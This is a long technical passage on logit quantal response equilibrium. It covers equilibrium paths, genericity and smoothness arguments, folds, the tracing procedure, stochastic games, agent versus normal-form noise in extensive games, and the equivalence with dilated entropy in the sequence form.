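The contraction argument covers only the start of the path, so the rest requires Browder's fixed-point theorem of 1960. Solan and Solan (2021), in *Browder's Theorem through Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, state it for a continuous function f(t, x) that maps a simplex to itself at each t from 0 to 1. The pairs (t, x) with f(t, x) = x then contain a connected set that spans the whole range of t. The theorem also holds for the set of profiles in a game.

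For the logit map, this gives a connected set of equilibria from λ = 0 up to any finite λ. The set contains uniform play, which is the only solution at λ = 0.

To include infinite λ, let t = λ/(1 + λ), so that t = 1 corresponds to infinite precision. A player may have many best responses at t = 1, so the map is no longer a function. *A note on a theorem of F. Browder* (Mas-Colell, 1974) extends the theorem to set-valued maps. The sets must be non-empty, closed and convex, and a limit of responses must itself be a response to the limiting profile. Sets of best responses are non-empty, closed and convex, and the limit condition follows from the regret bound, which goes to zero as λ grows.

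Herings proved in 2002 that a connected set of solutions runs from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game, whatever its payoffs.

A connected set can still be hard to follow. For example, the graph of sin(1/x) for x > 0, together with the vertical segment from −1 to 1 at x = 0, is connected, but a point moving along the graph towards x = 0 keeps oscillating between −1 and 1 and never converges. A connected set can also branch, which does happen in simple games.

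### When the set is a smooth curve

Two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both actions have the same payoff against uniform play, so uniform play is a Nash equilibrium and also a logit equilibrium at every λ. At λ = 2, two more curves of solutions split off from it, one leading to both players choosing A and the other to both choosing B. The connected set that starts at λ = 0 therefore reaches all three Nash equilibria, and the equations don't determine which curve to follow after the crossing.

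A small change in the payoffs removes the crossing. If the payoff from choosing A rises by 0.01 whatever the other player does, the principal branch leads smoothly to the equilibrium where both players choose A. The other two equilibria lie on a separate branch with a fold near λ = 2.13.

This remedy works in general. For each player i, pick one action as a baseline and call it 0. A fully mixed profile is a logit equilibrium if, for every other action a,

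ln(σᵢ(a)/σᵢ(0)) = λ[uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(0, σ₋ᵢ)]

These N equations have N + 1 unknowns, the N free probabilities and λ, so the solutions should form a curve. This can fail where the equations are not independent to first order, as at the crossing in the matching game.

Now add a bonus bᵢ(a) to the payoff of every non-baseline action. For any fully mixed profile and any λ > 0, exactly one list of bonuses makes that profile a logit equilibrium:

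bᵢ(a) = ln(σᵢ(a)/σᵢ(0))/λ − [uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(0, σ₋ᵢ)]

This defines a smooth function from N + 1 variables to N bonuses. Sard's theorem implies that, for almost every list of bonuses, the derivative has full rank at every point that produces that list. The implicit function theorem then implies that these points form smooth curves that do not cross. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so bonuses drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one, however small the bonuses are. A property that holds for almost every choice of payoffs is called generic.

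Changing the starting point has the same effect without changing the payoffs. With a reference profile r, the left-hand side of the equilibrium condition becomes ln(σᵢ(a)/σᵢ(0)) − ln(rᵢ(a)/rᵢ(0)). For every fully mixed profile and every λ, exactly one r solves the equations, so Sard's theorem applies again. So in every game, almost every starting profile gives smooth curves, and any limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

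*Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (Solan and Solan, 2019) studies the same equations with λ fixed and all the payoffs varying. The set of all pairs of a game and one of its logit equilibria is then always smooth, and as λ grows it uniformly approximates the corresponding set for Nash equilibrium, which is not smooth. Crossings can still occur along the path of a single game, because a slice through a smooth surface need not be smooth. For example, a horizontal cut through a mountain pass, at exactly the height of the pass, gives two crossing lines.

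### How the branches fit together

Once the solutions form smooth curves, a curve can end only at λ = 0 or as λ goes to infinity. It cannot reach the boundary of the set of profiles at bounded λ, because every probability there stays above some positive number. There is only one solution at λ = 0, so only the principal branch has an end there, and λ must go to infinity at its other end.

Any other curve either is a closed loop or has both ends at infinite λ. Bland and Turocy describe the latter as connecting two Nash equilibria and note that each must have at least one turning point at finite λ. The second branch in the stag hunt is an example.

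The number of solutions at a given λ is odd, except at values where a curve touches and turns back. The principal branch starts on one side of the given λ and finishes on the other, so it crosses that value an odd number of times, while every other curve crosses it an even number of times. McKelvey and Palfrey proved this result for generic games.

### When the path has a single limit

The regret bound guarantees that every limit point of the principal branch is a Nash equilibrium, but a curve could have several limit points if it kept moving between them.

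In a generic normal-form game, the curve converges to a single point. The limit points of a continuous curve form a connected set, and here they are all Nash equilibria, of which a generic game has only finitely many. A connected subset of a finite set has at most one point, so the curve has only one limit. McKelvey and Palfrey's selection theorem combines this with smoothness to show that, for almost all payoffs, one path leads from uniform play to one Nash equilibrium.

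This theorem usually doesn't cover games that come from trees, because they can have segments of Nash equilibria, as the entry game does. Herings and Peeters call degeneracy "the rule rather than the exception" for the normal forms of such games, even when the payoffs in the tree are random. A curve could in principle move back and forth along a segment.

A result from mathematical logic rules this out. The logit conditions use only addition, multiplication and the exponential function. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013) describes an o-minimal structure, a family of sets that contains everything definable from these operations. By the definition in *MF-OMO* (2022), every set of real numbers in such a family is a finite union of intervals and single points.

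If the principal branch is a smooth curve, it has finitely many folds, and beyond the last one each action probability is a function of λ. The values of λ at which this probability exceeds a given threshold form a finite union of intervals, so from some λ onwards the probability either stays above the threshold or stays at or below it. Since this holds for every threshold, the probability converges. Together with the argument about starting profiles, this shows that in every finite game, the path from almost every starting profile is a smooth curve that leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

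Uniform play can be one of the exceptional starting profiles, as in the matching game. Starting slightly closer to A or slightly closer to B then leads to different equilibria, so the equilibrium reached depends on an arbitrary choice.

In the minority game, logit equilibrium selects from a segment of Nash equilibria. Three players each choose one of two sides, and a player earns 1 for being alone on a side and 0 otherwise. If one player is on the left and another on the right, the third cannot be alone and is indifferent, so every probability r that the third player chooses left gives a Nash equilibrium. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) proves that only r = 0, 1/2 and 1 are limits of logit equilibria.

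This is because the third player still responds to the rare mistakes of the other two. If r stays strictly between 0 and 1, each of the others has a strict preference, so their mistakes become exponentially rare as λ grows. The third player's payoff difference shrinks at the same exponential rate, which is faster than λ grows, so λ times this difference goes to zero and the third player's choice becomes uniform.

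### When the principal branch itself folds

In the stag hunt, a program could reach the Hare equilibrium by raising λ in small steps and re-solving the equations from the previous solution each time. This fails in some other games because the principal branch turns back toward smaller λ.

Suppose three people each choose A or B. B always pays 0. A pays 8 to someone who is the only one to choose it, −5 to each of two people who choose it, and 4 to each if all three do. If everyone chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff from A is 22p² − 26p + 8, which is always positive. The symmetric logit equilibria satisfy

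λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (22p² − 26p + 8)

As p rises from 0.5 to about 0.655, λ rises from 0 to 1.569. λ then falls to about 0.904 as p continues to rise to 0.915. After that, λ rises without bound as p approaches 1. This curve is the whole principal branch, and it ends where all three choose A. At λ = 1.2, it passes through three solutions, where p is about 0.594, 0.764 and 0.990.

A program that only raises λ cannot follow the path past the first fold. Just above λ = 1.569 there is no solution near p = 0.655, and the only symmetric solution has p close to 0.998. The solver may fail or jump to a distant solution. In this game, that solution could be further along the same branch or on a branch leading to one of three other equilibria, in which exactly one person chooses A. The result would still be a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the limiting logit equilibrium. To stay on the path, a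 program has to treat λ as an unknown, like the probabilities, and measure progress by distance along the curve, so that λ can fall.

Folds also complicate fitting the model to observed choices, because λ alone may not identify a solution. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) therefore selects the point on the principal branch that best fits the data. It includes the limiting Nash equilibrium as a candidate only if numerical checks confirm that the branch converges to it.

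Extra solutions can appear even in games with a single Nash equilibrium. Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, study games with two players and two actions each. They prove that the only singularities in these games are folds and cusps, where a cusp is a point at which two folds meet. They also find pairs of opposed bifurcations, where solutions split and later merge, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

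A game can have several logit equilibria at a moderate λ but only one Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose defecting pays 21 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. At λ = 1, this game has three logit equilibria. Both players defect with probability 0.925 in one, and in the other two, one player defects with probability 0.998 and the other with probability 0.739. By λ = 5 only the symmetric equilibrium is left, and it converges to mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium, as λ grows.

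### The linear tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection uses an older path, the linear tracing procedure, which Harsanyi introduced in 1975. It starts with a prior ρ, a profile that describes what players initially expect of each other. At stage t, player i's payoff is

vᵢ(t, σ) = t uᵢ(σ) + (1 − t) uᵢ(σᵢ, ρ₋ᵢ)

At t = 0, players choose best responses to the prior. As t rises, they put more weight on the other players' actual strategies, and at t = 1 they are playing the original game. Mas-Colell's theorem shows that every game has a connected set of solutions from t = 0 to t = 1. Herings and Peeters report that for almost all games and priors, this set contains only one path between the two ends.

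With a uniform prior, we can trace the stag hunt by hand. If the hunters choose Stag with probability p, each acts as if the other's probability were tp + (1 − t)/2. At t = 0 this is 1/2, so both choose Hare. With p = 0, the assumed probability falls as t rises, so the path stays at Hare. A second branch appears at t = 1/2, with both hunters choosing Stag. One arm stays at p = 1, and on the other p = 1/2 + 1/(4t), which falls to 3/4 at t = 1. The three equilibria are therefore connected as they are on the logit path, but the second branch turns at a corner instead of a smooth fold.

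The main path can have corners too. Herings and Peeters trace a two-player game with two actions each and a single, mixed equilibrium. Until t = 1/2, each player plays only one action. Then t stays at 1/2 while player 1's probability of the first action rises from 0 to 5/6. After that both players mix, and their probabilities of the first action move to 2/3 and 3/4. *A Differentiable Homotopy to Compute Nash Equilibria of n-Person Games* (2001) removes such corners with a change of variables. Each action has one variable, which determines the action's probability when positive and its payoff shortfall when negative. Squaring the variable in both cases makes the switch between them smooth.

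Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, gives the logit path an interpretation analogous to the tracing procedure. Differentiating the equilibrium condition along the path shows how players adjust. For any two actions a and b of player i,

d/dλ ln(σᵢ(a)/σᵢ(b)) = Δ + λ dΔ/dλ, where Δ = uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)

The first term moves probability towards the action that currently has the higher payoff. If payoffs were fixed, it would be the only term, and the path would follow the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, with λ as time. The second term reflects how the other players' behaviour changes along the path. In the stag hunt at p = 0.25, the log odds of Stag fall at a rate of about 3.4 per unit of λ, of which 2 comes from the current payoff gap and 1.4 from the other hunter's move towards Hare.

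In the tracing procedure, players choose best responses to beliefs that are partly out of date, whereas on the logit path their beliefs about each other are correct at every λ but their responses are noisy. Doubling one player's payoffs has no effect on the tracing path, because that player's best responses stay the same, but on the logit path it doubles that player's precision relative to the others. Bland and Turocy show that multiplying all payoffs by one positive constant leaves the set of logit profiles unchanged.

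### Logit equilibrium in stochastic games

A stochastic game moves between states. In each state the players choose actions simultaneously, receive payoffs and affect the probabilities of the next state. They discount later payoffs by a factor δ < 1 per period. A Markov perfect equilibrium is an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state and is optimal in every state.

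Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium*, extend logit equilibrium to these games. The payoff in the logit formula becomes the value of an action, including its effect on the future:

Qᵢ(s, a) = expected payoff now + δ × expected value of the next state

In state s, player i chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(λQᵢ(s, a)), and the value of the state to player i is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) under those probabilities. The unknowns are the action probabilities and the state values. At λ = 0, play is uniform in every state, and the values are the unique solution of a system of linear equations.

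Because values include future payoffs, the same λ can make choices much more precise than in a one-shot game. If δ = 0.95 and an action moves play permanently to a state that pays 1 more in every later period, the action's value is higher by 0.95/0.05 = 19. At λ = 0.1, a player favours it by odds of about 6.7 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 for a single gain of 1.

Eibelshäuser and Poensgen prove that a logit equilibrium exists in every finite discounted stochastic game and that the limits of these equilibria as λ → ∞ are Markov perfect equilibria. They also state that, in all such games, a branch connects the solution at λ = 0 to a unique limit. A stochastic game with one state and no weight on the future is an ordinary simultaneous game, so this claim also covers the matching game. In that game, the connected set that starts at uniform play reaches three equilibria, so a unique limit requires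 either a rule for which arm to follow at the crossing or a small perturbation that removes the crossing.

Herings and Peeters (2004) extended the tracing procedure to stochastic games and obtained a unique path for generic games. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) added logarithmic penalty terms, which keep the path smooth and all probabilities positive. They report that their version is guaranteed to converge in every finite discounted stochastic game, not only in generic ones.

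## Noise over whole plans and noise at each move

In a simultaneous game, a logit player makes a single noisy choice. In an extensive game, players can either choose a complete plan with logit noise before play starts and then carry it out exactly, or make a separate noisy choice at each information set. These two assumptions give different equilibria at the same precision, and the paths of these equilibria can end at different Nash equilibria.

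In a normal-form logit equilibrium, each player chooses a plan from the reduced normal form with probability proportional to exp(λ × the plan's expected payoff). This expected payoff is an average over all the ways the game can go, including those that never reach some of the player's information sets.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, introduced the agent version. In an agent logit equilibrium, a separate agent chooses at each information set I and compares payoffs conditional on play having reached I:

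β_I(a) = exp(λu(a | I)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b | I))

Here β_I(a) is the probability of action a at I, and u(a | I) is the player's expected payoff if play has reached I, the agent chooses a, and everyone, including the player's other agents, follows β afterwards.

If I contains several nodes, the agent also needs a belief about which of them play has reached. Let ω(h) be the probability that play reaches node h, and ω(I) the probability that it reaches any node in I. Bayes' rule gives the belief μ(h) = ω(h)/ω(I), and u(a | I) is the average of the payoffs from the nodes in I, weighted by μ(h). At finite λ every action has positive probability. If every chance move does too, ω(I) is positive and the belief is well defined.

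Proving that an equilibrium exists takes one more step than in a simultaneous game, because beliefs can be undefined when some probabilities are zero. If a player's payoffs differ by at most D across the whole tree, a logit response gives each of m actions a probability of at least exp(−λD)/m. Beliefs are continuous on the set of profiles that satisfy this bound, and logit responses to those profiles also satisfy it, so Brouwer's theorem applies on that set.

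The two versions can differ even at λ = 0. In a centipede game, two players take turns, and each can either stop the game or pass the move to the other. A player with three turns has four reduced plans: stop at the first, second or third turn, or never stop. The game ends immediately with probability 1/4 if the first mover picks one of these plans at random, and with probability 1/2 if they pick an action at random at each turn. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) gives the same two figures for its games, and notes that the full normal form also gives 1/2. This is because four of the eight full plans stop at the first turn.

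### The entry game both ways

In the short entry game, let x be the probability that the incumbent accommodates and y the probability that the entrant comes in. The entrant gets 1 from Out, and 1.5x − 2.5(1 − x) = 4x − 2.5 from In. The entrant moves first, so its information set has reach probability 1 and its equation is the same in both versions:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = λ(4x − 3.5)

The incumbent's equation is different. Accommodate pays 1 more than Fight if the entrant comes in, and the same if it stays out. As a plan, Accommodate is therefore better by y on average:

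ln(x/(1 − x)) = λy

An agent who moves only after entry compares 1 with 0:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ

| λ | x, over plans | y, over plans | x, separate agents | y, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.217 | 0.731 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.059 | 0.881 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.012 | 0.953 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 0.0006 | 0.993 | 0.914 |

When the noise is over whole plans, the path ends with the entrant staying out and the incumbent accommodating with probability 1/2. This is one of the Nash equilibria that rely on a non-credible threat.

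With separate agents, the path ends at In and Accommodate, the subgame perfect equilibrium. The entrant's probability of choosing In first falls to about 0.356 near λ = 0.84, then returns to 1/2 at λ = ln 7 ≈ 1.95, where x reaches 7/8. For larger λ, In has the higher payoff.

The agent version also handles the longer entry game, where the entrant can start a price war after the incumbent accommodates. The entrant's second agent chooses Settle over War with odds of exp(1.5λ) to 1, however unlikely play is to reach that move. As λ grows, the probability of War therefore goes to zero, and the first agent has no reason to stay out for fear of a price war.

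### Why the incumbent's plan stays random

With noise over whole plans, raising λ makes the incumbent more sensitive to payoff differences, but it also shrinks the payoff difference between the incumbent's two plans, which equals y. When x is close to 1/2, the payoff from In is 1.5 lower than the payoff from Out, so y is roughly exp(−1.5λ). The incumbent's log odds are then about λ exp(−1.5λ), which goes to zero as λ rises and is about 0.000003 at λ = 10.

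The path also never reaches the other equilibrium. If λy reached 1, x would be 0.731 and the entrant's expected payoff from In would be 0.576 lower than from Out. The entrant's equation would then require λ = 1 + exp(0.576λ), which has no solution. Since λy starts at 0 and changes continuously along the path, it stays below 1. This keeps y below exp(−0.576λ), so λy goes to zero and x goes to 1/2 as λ grows.

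The equilibrium (In, Accommodate) is also a limit of normal-form logit equilibria, but it lies on another branch, which folds near λ = 3.69. The other arm of that branch leads to Out with x = 7/8, where the entrant is indifferent. Among the equilibria in which the entrant stays out, only those with x = 1/2 and x = 7/8 are limits of normal-form logit equilibria.

The regret bound does not prevent this. At λ = 3, the incumbent's regret over plans is y(1 − x), or about 0.006. If entry occurs, the incumbent's expected loss from sometimes fighting is 1 − x, or about 0.49. In the agent version, this conditional loss is 0.047.

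The limit over plans also fails normal-form perfection, because Fight is weakly dominated but has probability 1/2. Hou and colleagues note that limits of ordinary logit equilibria can fail this way, and describe a variant from earlier work by Cao and others that corrects the problem. In this variant, each player evaluates plans against the others' strategies mixed with small trembles. The path follows a parameter t from 1 to 0, with precision λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1. Each plan s has tremble probability tη(s), where η(s) is a fixed positive number.

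The precision grows exponentially in 1/t, while the trembles shrink only in proportion to t. Suppose η is 0.05 for In. At λ = 1,000, the tremble towards In is about 0.006, but it still adds about 6.3 to the incumbent's log odds of accommodating. This contribution grows without limit as t approaches 0, so the incumbent ends up accommodating and the entrant comes in.

All limits of this variant are normal-form perfect, but they need not be sequential equilibria. In the longer entry game, Out and Fight can be a limit for some choices of trembles.

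### Entropy weighted by reach probability

An agent logit equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a game with an entropy bonus, but the bonus at each information set needs a weight. Let U(a, I) be the part of the player's expected payoff that comes from outcomes after action a at I, if the agent there chooses a. To compute it, multiply the payoff of each of these outcomes by its probability and add up the results. Dividing by the reach probability gives the conditional payoff, so

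U(a, I) = ω(I) u(a | I)

Cao and Dang construct what they call an entropy-barrier game. Apart from some small trembles, which we can leave out for now, the agent at I chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

(1 − t) Σₐ p(a)U(a, I) − tω(I) Σₐ p(a)[ln(p(a)/r(a)) − 1]

Here r is the reference distribution at I, and t falls from 1 to 0. The −1 only adds a constant, because the probabilities sum to 1. The agent takes ω(I) as given, since it depends only on moves made before I. At the maximum, all actions have the same marginal value ζ:

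(1 − t)U(a, I) − tω(I) ln(p(a)/r(a)) = ζ for every a

Replacing U(a, I) with ω(I)u(a | I) and dividing by tω(I) gives

((1 − t)/t) u(a | I) − ln(p(a)/r(a)) = ζ/(tω(I))

The right-hand side is the same for every action, so

p(a) = r(a) exp(λu(a | I)) / Σ_b r(b) exp(λu(b | I)), with λ = (1 − t)/t

This is the agent logit formula with a reference profile. At t = 1, λ is 0 and play follows the reference profile. As t goes to 0, λ goes to infinity.

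The reach probability cancels because it multiplies both the payoff and the entropy. If the entropy were not weighted in this way, the exponent would be λω(I)u(a | I). In the entry game, with a uniform reference profile, this would give the equation over plans, ln(x/(1 − x)) = λy. *IFlowNets* (2026), a paper on generative models that learn to play games with hidden information, describes agent logit equilibria as entropy-regularised Nash equilibria. That description is correct if the entropy is weighted by the reach probability or, equivalently, if the payoffs are conditional.

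### Every limit is a sequential equilibrium

Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, reports that if agent quantal response equilibria converge as the noise disappears, their limit is a sequential equilibrium. We can prove this in the logit case using the regret bound.

In a sequence of agent logit equilibria with λ going to infinity, every strategy is fully mixed, so Bayes' rule gives beliefs at every information set. Strategies and beliefs both lie in closed, bounded sets, so some subsequence of the pairs converges to a limit (β*, μ*). This limit is consistent by definition, because it is a limit of fully mixed strategies and their Bayesian beliefs.

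We still need to show sequential rationality. At any information set, the agent solves the ordinary logit problem with conditional payoffs, so changing only the action there can gain at most ln(m)/λ, where m is the largest number of actions at any information set.

A player might gain more by changing several moves together. Suppose that at an information set J the player considers a new strategy for J and everything after it. We can make the change in stages, following the order of play, by switching one more of the player's moves to the new strategy at each stage and keeping the old strategy for the moves after that.

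The earlier changes don't affect the player's beliefs at a later set I. By perfect recall, the same sequence of the player's own moves leads to every node in I. Changing the probabilities of those moves multiplies the probability of every node by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. (If the factor is zero, play never reaches I and a change there gains nothing.) Each stage therefore gains at most ln(m)/λ. If the player moves at most L times along any path, the whole change gains at most

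L ln(m)/λ

conditional on play having reached J. The conditional payoffs are sums of products of beliefs, action probabilities and final payoffs, so they are continuous. As λ goes to infinity, the bound goes to zero, and no change of strategy gains anything at the limit. This holds at every information set, including those that play never reaches in the limit, so (β*, μ*) is a sequential equilibrium.

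The same argument fails when the noise is over whole plans, because the logit condition then limits only the product of ω(I) and the conditional gain. If ω(I) goes to zero, the conditional gain can stay large, as it does for the incumbent in the entry game.

### Where beliefs come from along the path

In the entry game, the incumbent sees the entry, so its beliefs play no role. They do matter in Selten's horse, a three-player game that Cao and Dang solve by hand:

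- Player 1 chooses C or D. After C, player 2 chooses c or d.
- C followed by c ends the game, with a payoff of 1 for both player 1 and player 2.
- After D, or after C and d, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two happened.
- After D and L, player 1 gets 3 and player 3 gets 2. After D and R, both get 0.
- After C, d and L, players 1 and 2 each get 4 and player 3 gets 0. After C, d and R, players 1 and 2 get 0 and player 3 gets 1.

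In every sequential equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose C and c, so player 3 never moves. If player 3 assigns D a probability below 1/3, player 3 chooses R. If that probability is exactly 1/3, player 3 is indifferent and can choose L with any probability from 0 to 1/4.

Let p, q and r be the probabilities of D, d and L, and let μ be player 3's belief in D. The conditions for an agent logit equilibrium are

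- μ = p/(p + (1 − p)q)
- ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ[3r − (1 − q) − 4qr]
- ln(q/(1 − q)) = λ(4r − 1)
- ln(r/(1 − r)) = λ(3μ − 1)

These equations have exactly one solution at each λ. The first three imply that μ falls as r rises, while the last requires r to rise with μ.

| λ | D | d | L | Belief in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.804 | 0.603 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0031 | 0.106 | 0.262 |
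| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 8 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.0077 | 0.317 |

At λ = 100, player 3 almost certainly never moves, but the belief is still well defined because it depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. When λ is large, choosing D by mistake lowers player 1's payoff by about 1 − 3r, and choosing d by mistake lowers player 2's by about 1 − 4r. The loss from D is larger by r, so the odds of D against d are about exp(−λr).

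If r stayed well above zero, these odds would go to zero and player 3 would choose R. If r fell faster than 1/λ, the odds would approach 1 and player 3 would choose L. Neither case is consistent, so r is about ln(2)/λ when λ is large, which makes the odds about 1 to 2. The path therefore ends at C, c and R with a belief in D of exactly 1/3.

Trembles can change this result. In their full construction, Cao and Dang compute reach probabilities and payoffs from strategies with small trembles that vanish along with t. If the trembles towards D and d are equal and proportional to t, they soon become much larger than the logit mistakes, and on their own they would give a belief of 1/2, which makes L attractive. The probability of L then approaches 1/4, where player 2 loses almost nothing by choosing d, so logit mistakes towards d become common enough to bring the belief back to 1/3. The path ends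 at another sequential equilibrium, in which player 3 chooses L with probability 1/4.

With noise over whole plans, any path that ends at C and c also ends with L at probability 1/4, but for a different reason. If the limit were below 1/4, both mistakes would become exponentially rare. Player 3's incentive to prefer either move would then vanish, and the probability of L would return to 1/2, which is a contradiction. At the actual limit, D is far rarer than d, so the probability that player 3 assigns to D under Bayes' rule goes to zero, and player 3 should choose R for certain. The limiting strategies are therefore part of a sequential equilibrium, but the beliefs generated along the path do not support them.

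### One sequential equilibrium for almost all payoffs

McKelvey and Palfrey show that logit noise at each move selects a unique sequential equilibrium in an extensive game, for almost all payoffs at the ends of a fixed tree. The game must be finite with perfect recall, all agents must have the same λ, and the path of equilibria must start from uniform play.

We can adapt the smoothness argument for simultaneous games. At each information set, we choose one action as a baseline and give every other action a bonus, which is added to the player's payoff in every outcome that follows that action. By perfect recall, an earlier bonus is the same at every node of the player's later information sets, so it does not affect the choices there. We can therefore solve for the bonuses by working backwards from each player's last moves. For any fully mixed profile and any λ > 0, exactly one list of bonuses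 makes that profile an agent logit equilibrium. Sard's theorem then implies that the solutions form smooth curves for almost every list of bonuses.

As in simultaneous games, the principal branch must then continue to infinite λ. The o-minimality argument also applies, so strategies and beliefs converge to a single limit, which is a sequential equilibrium.

For a game with special payoffs, a randomly chosen starting profile also gives a smooth path with probability one. Cao and Dang instead add to the equations a small random perturbation that is zero at both ends of the path. Such a perturbation must shrink faster than the reach probabilities that multiply the payoffs, or it could outweigh the incentives at information sets that play rarely reaches. Choosing the starting profile at random avoids this problem.

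For almost all payoffs, the selected equilibrium also satisfies Selten's extensive-form trembling-hand perfection. This stricter condition requires actions to be optimal against small mistakes, not only in the limit where the mistakes have disappeared. Cao and Dang cite a 1994 result by Blume and Zame that trembling-hand perfection coincides with sequential equilibrium for almost all payoffs.

### The same game drawn as a different tree

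A special case shows why these results need generic payoffs. If the incumbent in the entry game must choose between Accommodate and Fight without knowing whether the entrant has come in, the normal form is unchanged, because the choice still affects payoffs only after entry. But the incumbent's information set now has reach probability 1, and its agent logit equation becomes ln(x/(1 − x)) = λy, the same as when the noise is over whole plans.

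The agent path in this tree therefore ends with the entrant out and the incumbent accommodating with probability 1/2. This is a sequential equilibrium of the new tree, because an incumbent certain that the entrant is out is indifferent between its two actions. It is not trembling-hand perfect, because any chance of entry makes Accommodate strictly better. The payoffs are special in that the incumbent earns the same profit after Out whichever action it takes.

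Some game theorists accept the invariance principle, which holds that game trees with the same reduced normal form should have the same solution. McKelvey and Palfrey acknowledge that agent logit equilibrium violates this principle, but argue that the violations match some of the differences seen in experiments.

The agent version can also give different probabilities when only the order of one player's decisions changes. In the earlier entry game with two products, the total probability of entry at λ = 1 is 0.529 if the entrant chooses directly among Out and the two products, but 0.360 if it first chooses between In and Out and then picks a product. The probability is higher with the single choice because logit noise gives weight to each of the two ways to enter. Both equilibrium paths still end with entry and accommodation. Normal-form logit equilibrium gives the same answer for both trees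 because they have the same reduced normal form.

Users of numerical software have to choose between the two versions. Gambit, an open-source game theory package, computes the agent version by default for any game entered as a tree, according to *Quantal response equilibria* in its documentation. Setting the option use_strategic=True makes it use reduced plans. For the original entry game, the default path leads to entry and accommodation, while the path computed with reduced plans leads to the empty threat.

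## Entropy over action sequences in the sequence form

The logit formula for noise over whole plans has one term for every plan, and even simple games can have too many plans to list. In *What Game Are We Playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) use a poker game in which each player holds one card and has two information sets for each card they might hold. With 13 cards, a player has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) full plans but only 52 action sequences. Merging equivalent plans still leaves the first player with 3¹³ (about 1.6 million) and doesn't reduce the second player's number at all.

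Fortunately, the sum over plans factorises. In the earlier example with ten parallel information sets and two actions at each, a plan's expected payoff is a sum of ten parts, one from each set, so exp(λ × payoff) is a product of ten factors. Adding up these products over all 1,024 plans gives the same result as

(A₁ + B₁)(A₂ + B₂) ⋯ (A₁₀ + B₁₀)

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the factors for the two actions at set k. Twenty exponentials do the work of 1,024 products. When a player moves more than once on a path, the brackets nest inside one another, but the number of exponentials still grows only with the number of actions.

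### Dilated entropy

The entropy of a mixed strategy simplifies in a similar way. Let w be a player's realisation plan. (The letter x stands for the incumbent's probability of accommodating, as before.) For an information set I, w(I) is the weight on the player's own actions leading to I, and w(I, a) is the weight on those actions followed by a. The probability of a at I is β_I(a) = w(I, a)/w(I). Dilated entropy is the sum of the local entropies, each multiplied by w(I):

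D(w) = Σ_I w(I)H(β_I) = −Σ_I Σₐ w(I, a) ln(w(I, a)/w(I))

Information sets with w(I) = 0 contribute nothing.

In the longer entry game, suppose the entrant chooses In with probability 2/3 and then Settle with probability 1/2. The first choice has entropy 0.637, and the second has entropy 0.693, weighted by 2/3. The total is 1.099, or ln 3, the entropy of a uniform choice among the three reduced plans.

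The multiplier w(I) depends only on the player's own moves, whereas the agent version weights entropy by the full reach probability, which also depends on the moves of chance and the other players. In the short entry game, the incumbent's w(I) is always 1, so the incumbent's entropy keeps its full weight even as the payoff at stake shrinks with the probability of entry.

### Why it equals the entropy over plans

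Different mixed strategies can produce the same realisation plan. Suppose a player has two parallel information sets and chooses left or right with equal probability at each. Tossing a separate coin for each set gives a mixed strategy with entropy 2 ln 2, while tossing one coin and using the result at both sets gives entropy ln 2. Both strategies have the same expected payoff, because play reaches at most one of the two sets. A player with an entropy bonus therefore prefers separate coins.

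In general, D(w) is the largest entropy of any mixed strategy over reduced plans that produces w. Only the strategy that randomises independently at each information set attains it. To prove this, call that strategy p*. It gives a plan s the probability

p*(s) = Π_I β_I(s(I))

where the product covers the information sets that s allows play to reach, and s(I) is the action that s takes at I. Now let p be any mixed strategy that produces w. A plan drawn from p leads to I and takes action a there with probability w(I, a). Averaging −ln p*(s) over these plans gives

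−Σₛ p(s) ln p*(s) = −Σ_I Σₐ w(I, a) ln β_I(a) = D(w)

and subtracting the relative entropy of p to p* from both sides gives

H(p) = D(w) − Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s)/p*(s))

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, which proves the claim.

A logit player chooses a mixed strategy p to maximise expected payoff plus τH(p). Expected payoff depends on p only through its realisation plan w, so the player can first choose w to maximise expected payoff plus τD(w), and then take the highest-entropy strategy that produces w. The realisation plans of normal-form logit equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the sequence-form game in which each player receives the bonus τD(w).

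Ling and colleagues proved this for two-player zero-sum games with λ = 1. Their proof starts at the bottom of the tree and replaces groups of parallel information sets with lists of plans, without changing the solution, until only plans are left. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) restates the result for λ = 1, and *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) states it for a general entropy weight. Some definitions of dilated entropy allow an extra constant at each information set, but the equivalence holds only if every constant is 1. A constant of 2 at one set would halve the precision there, and the solution would generally no longer be logit over plans.

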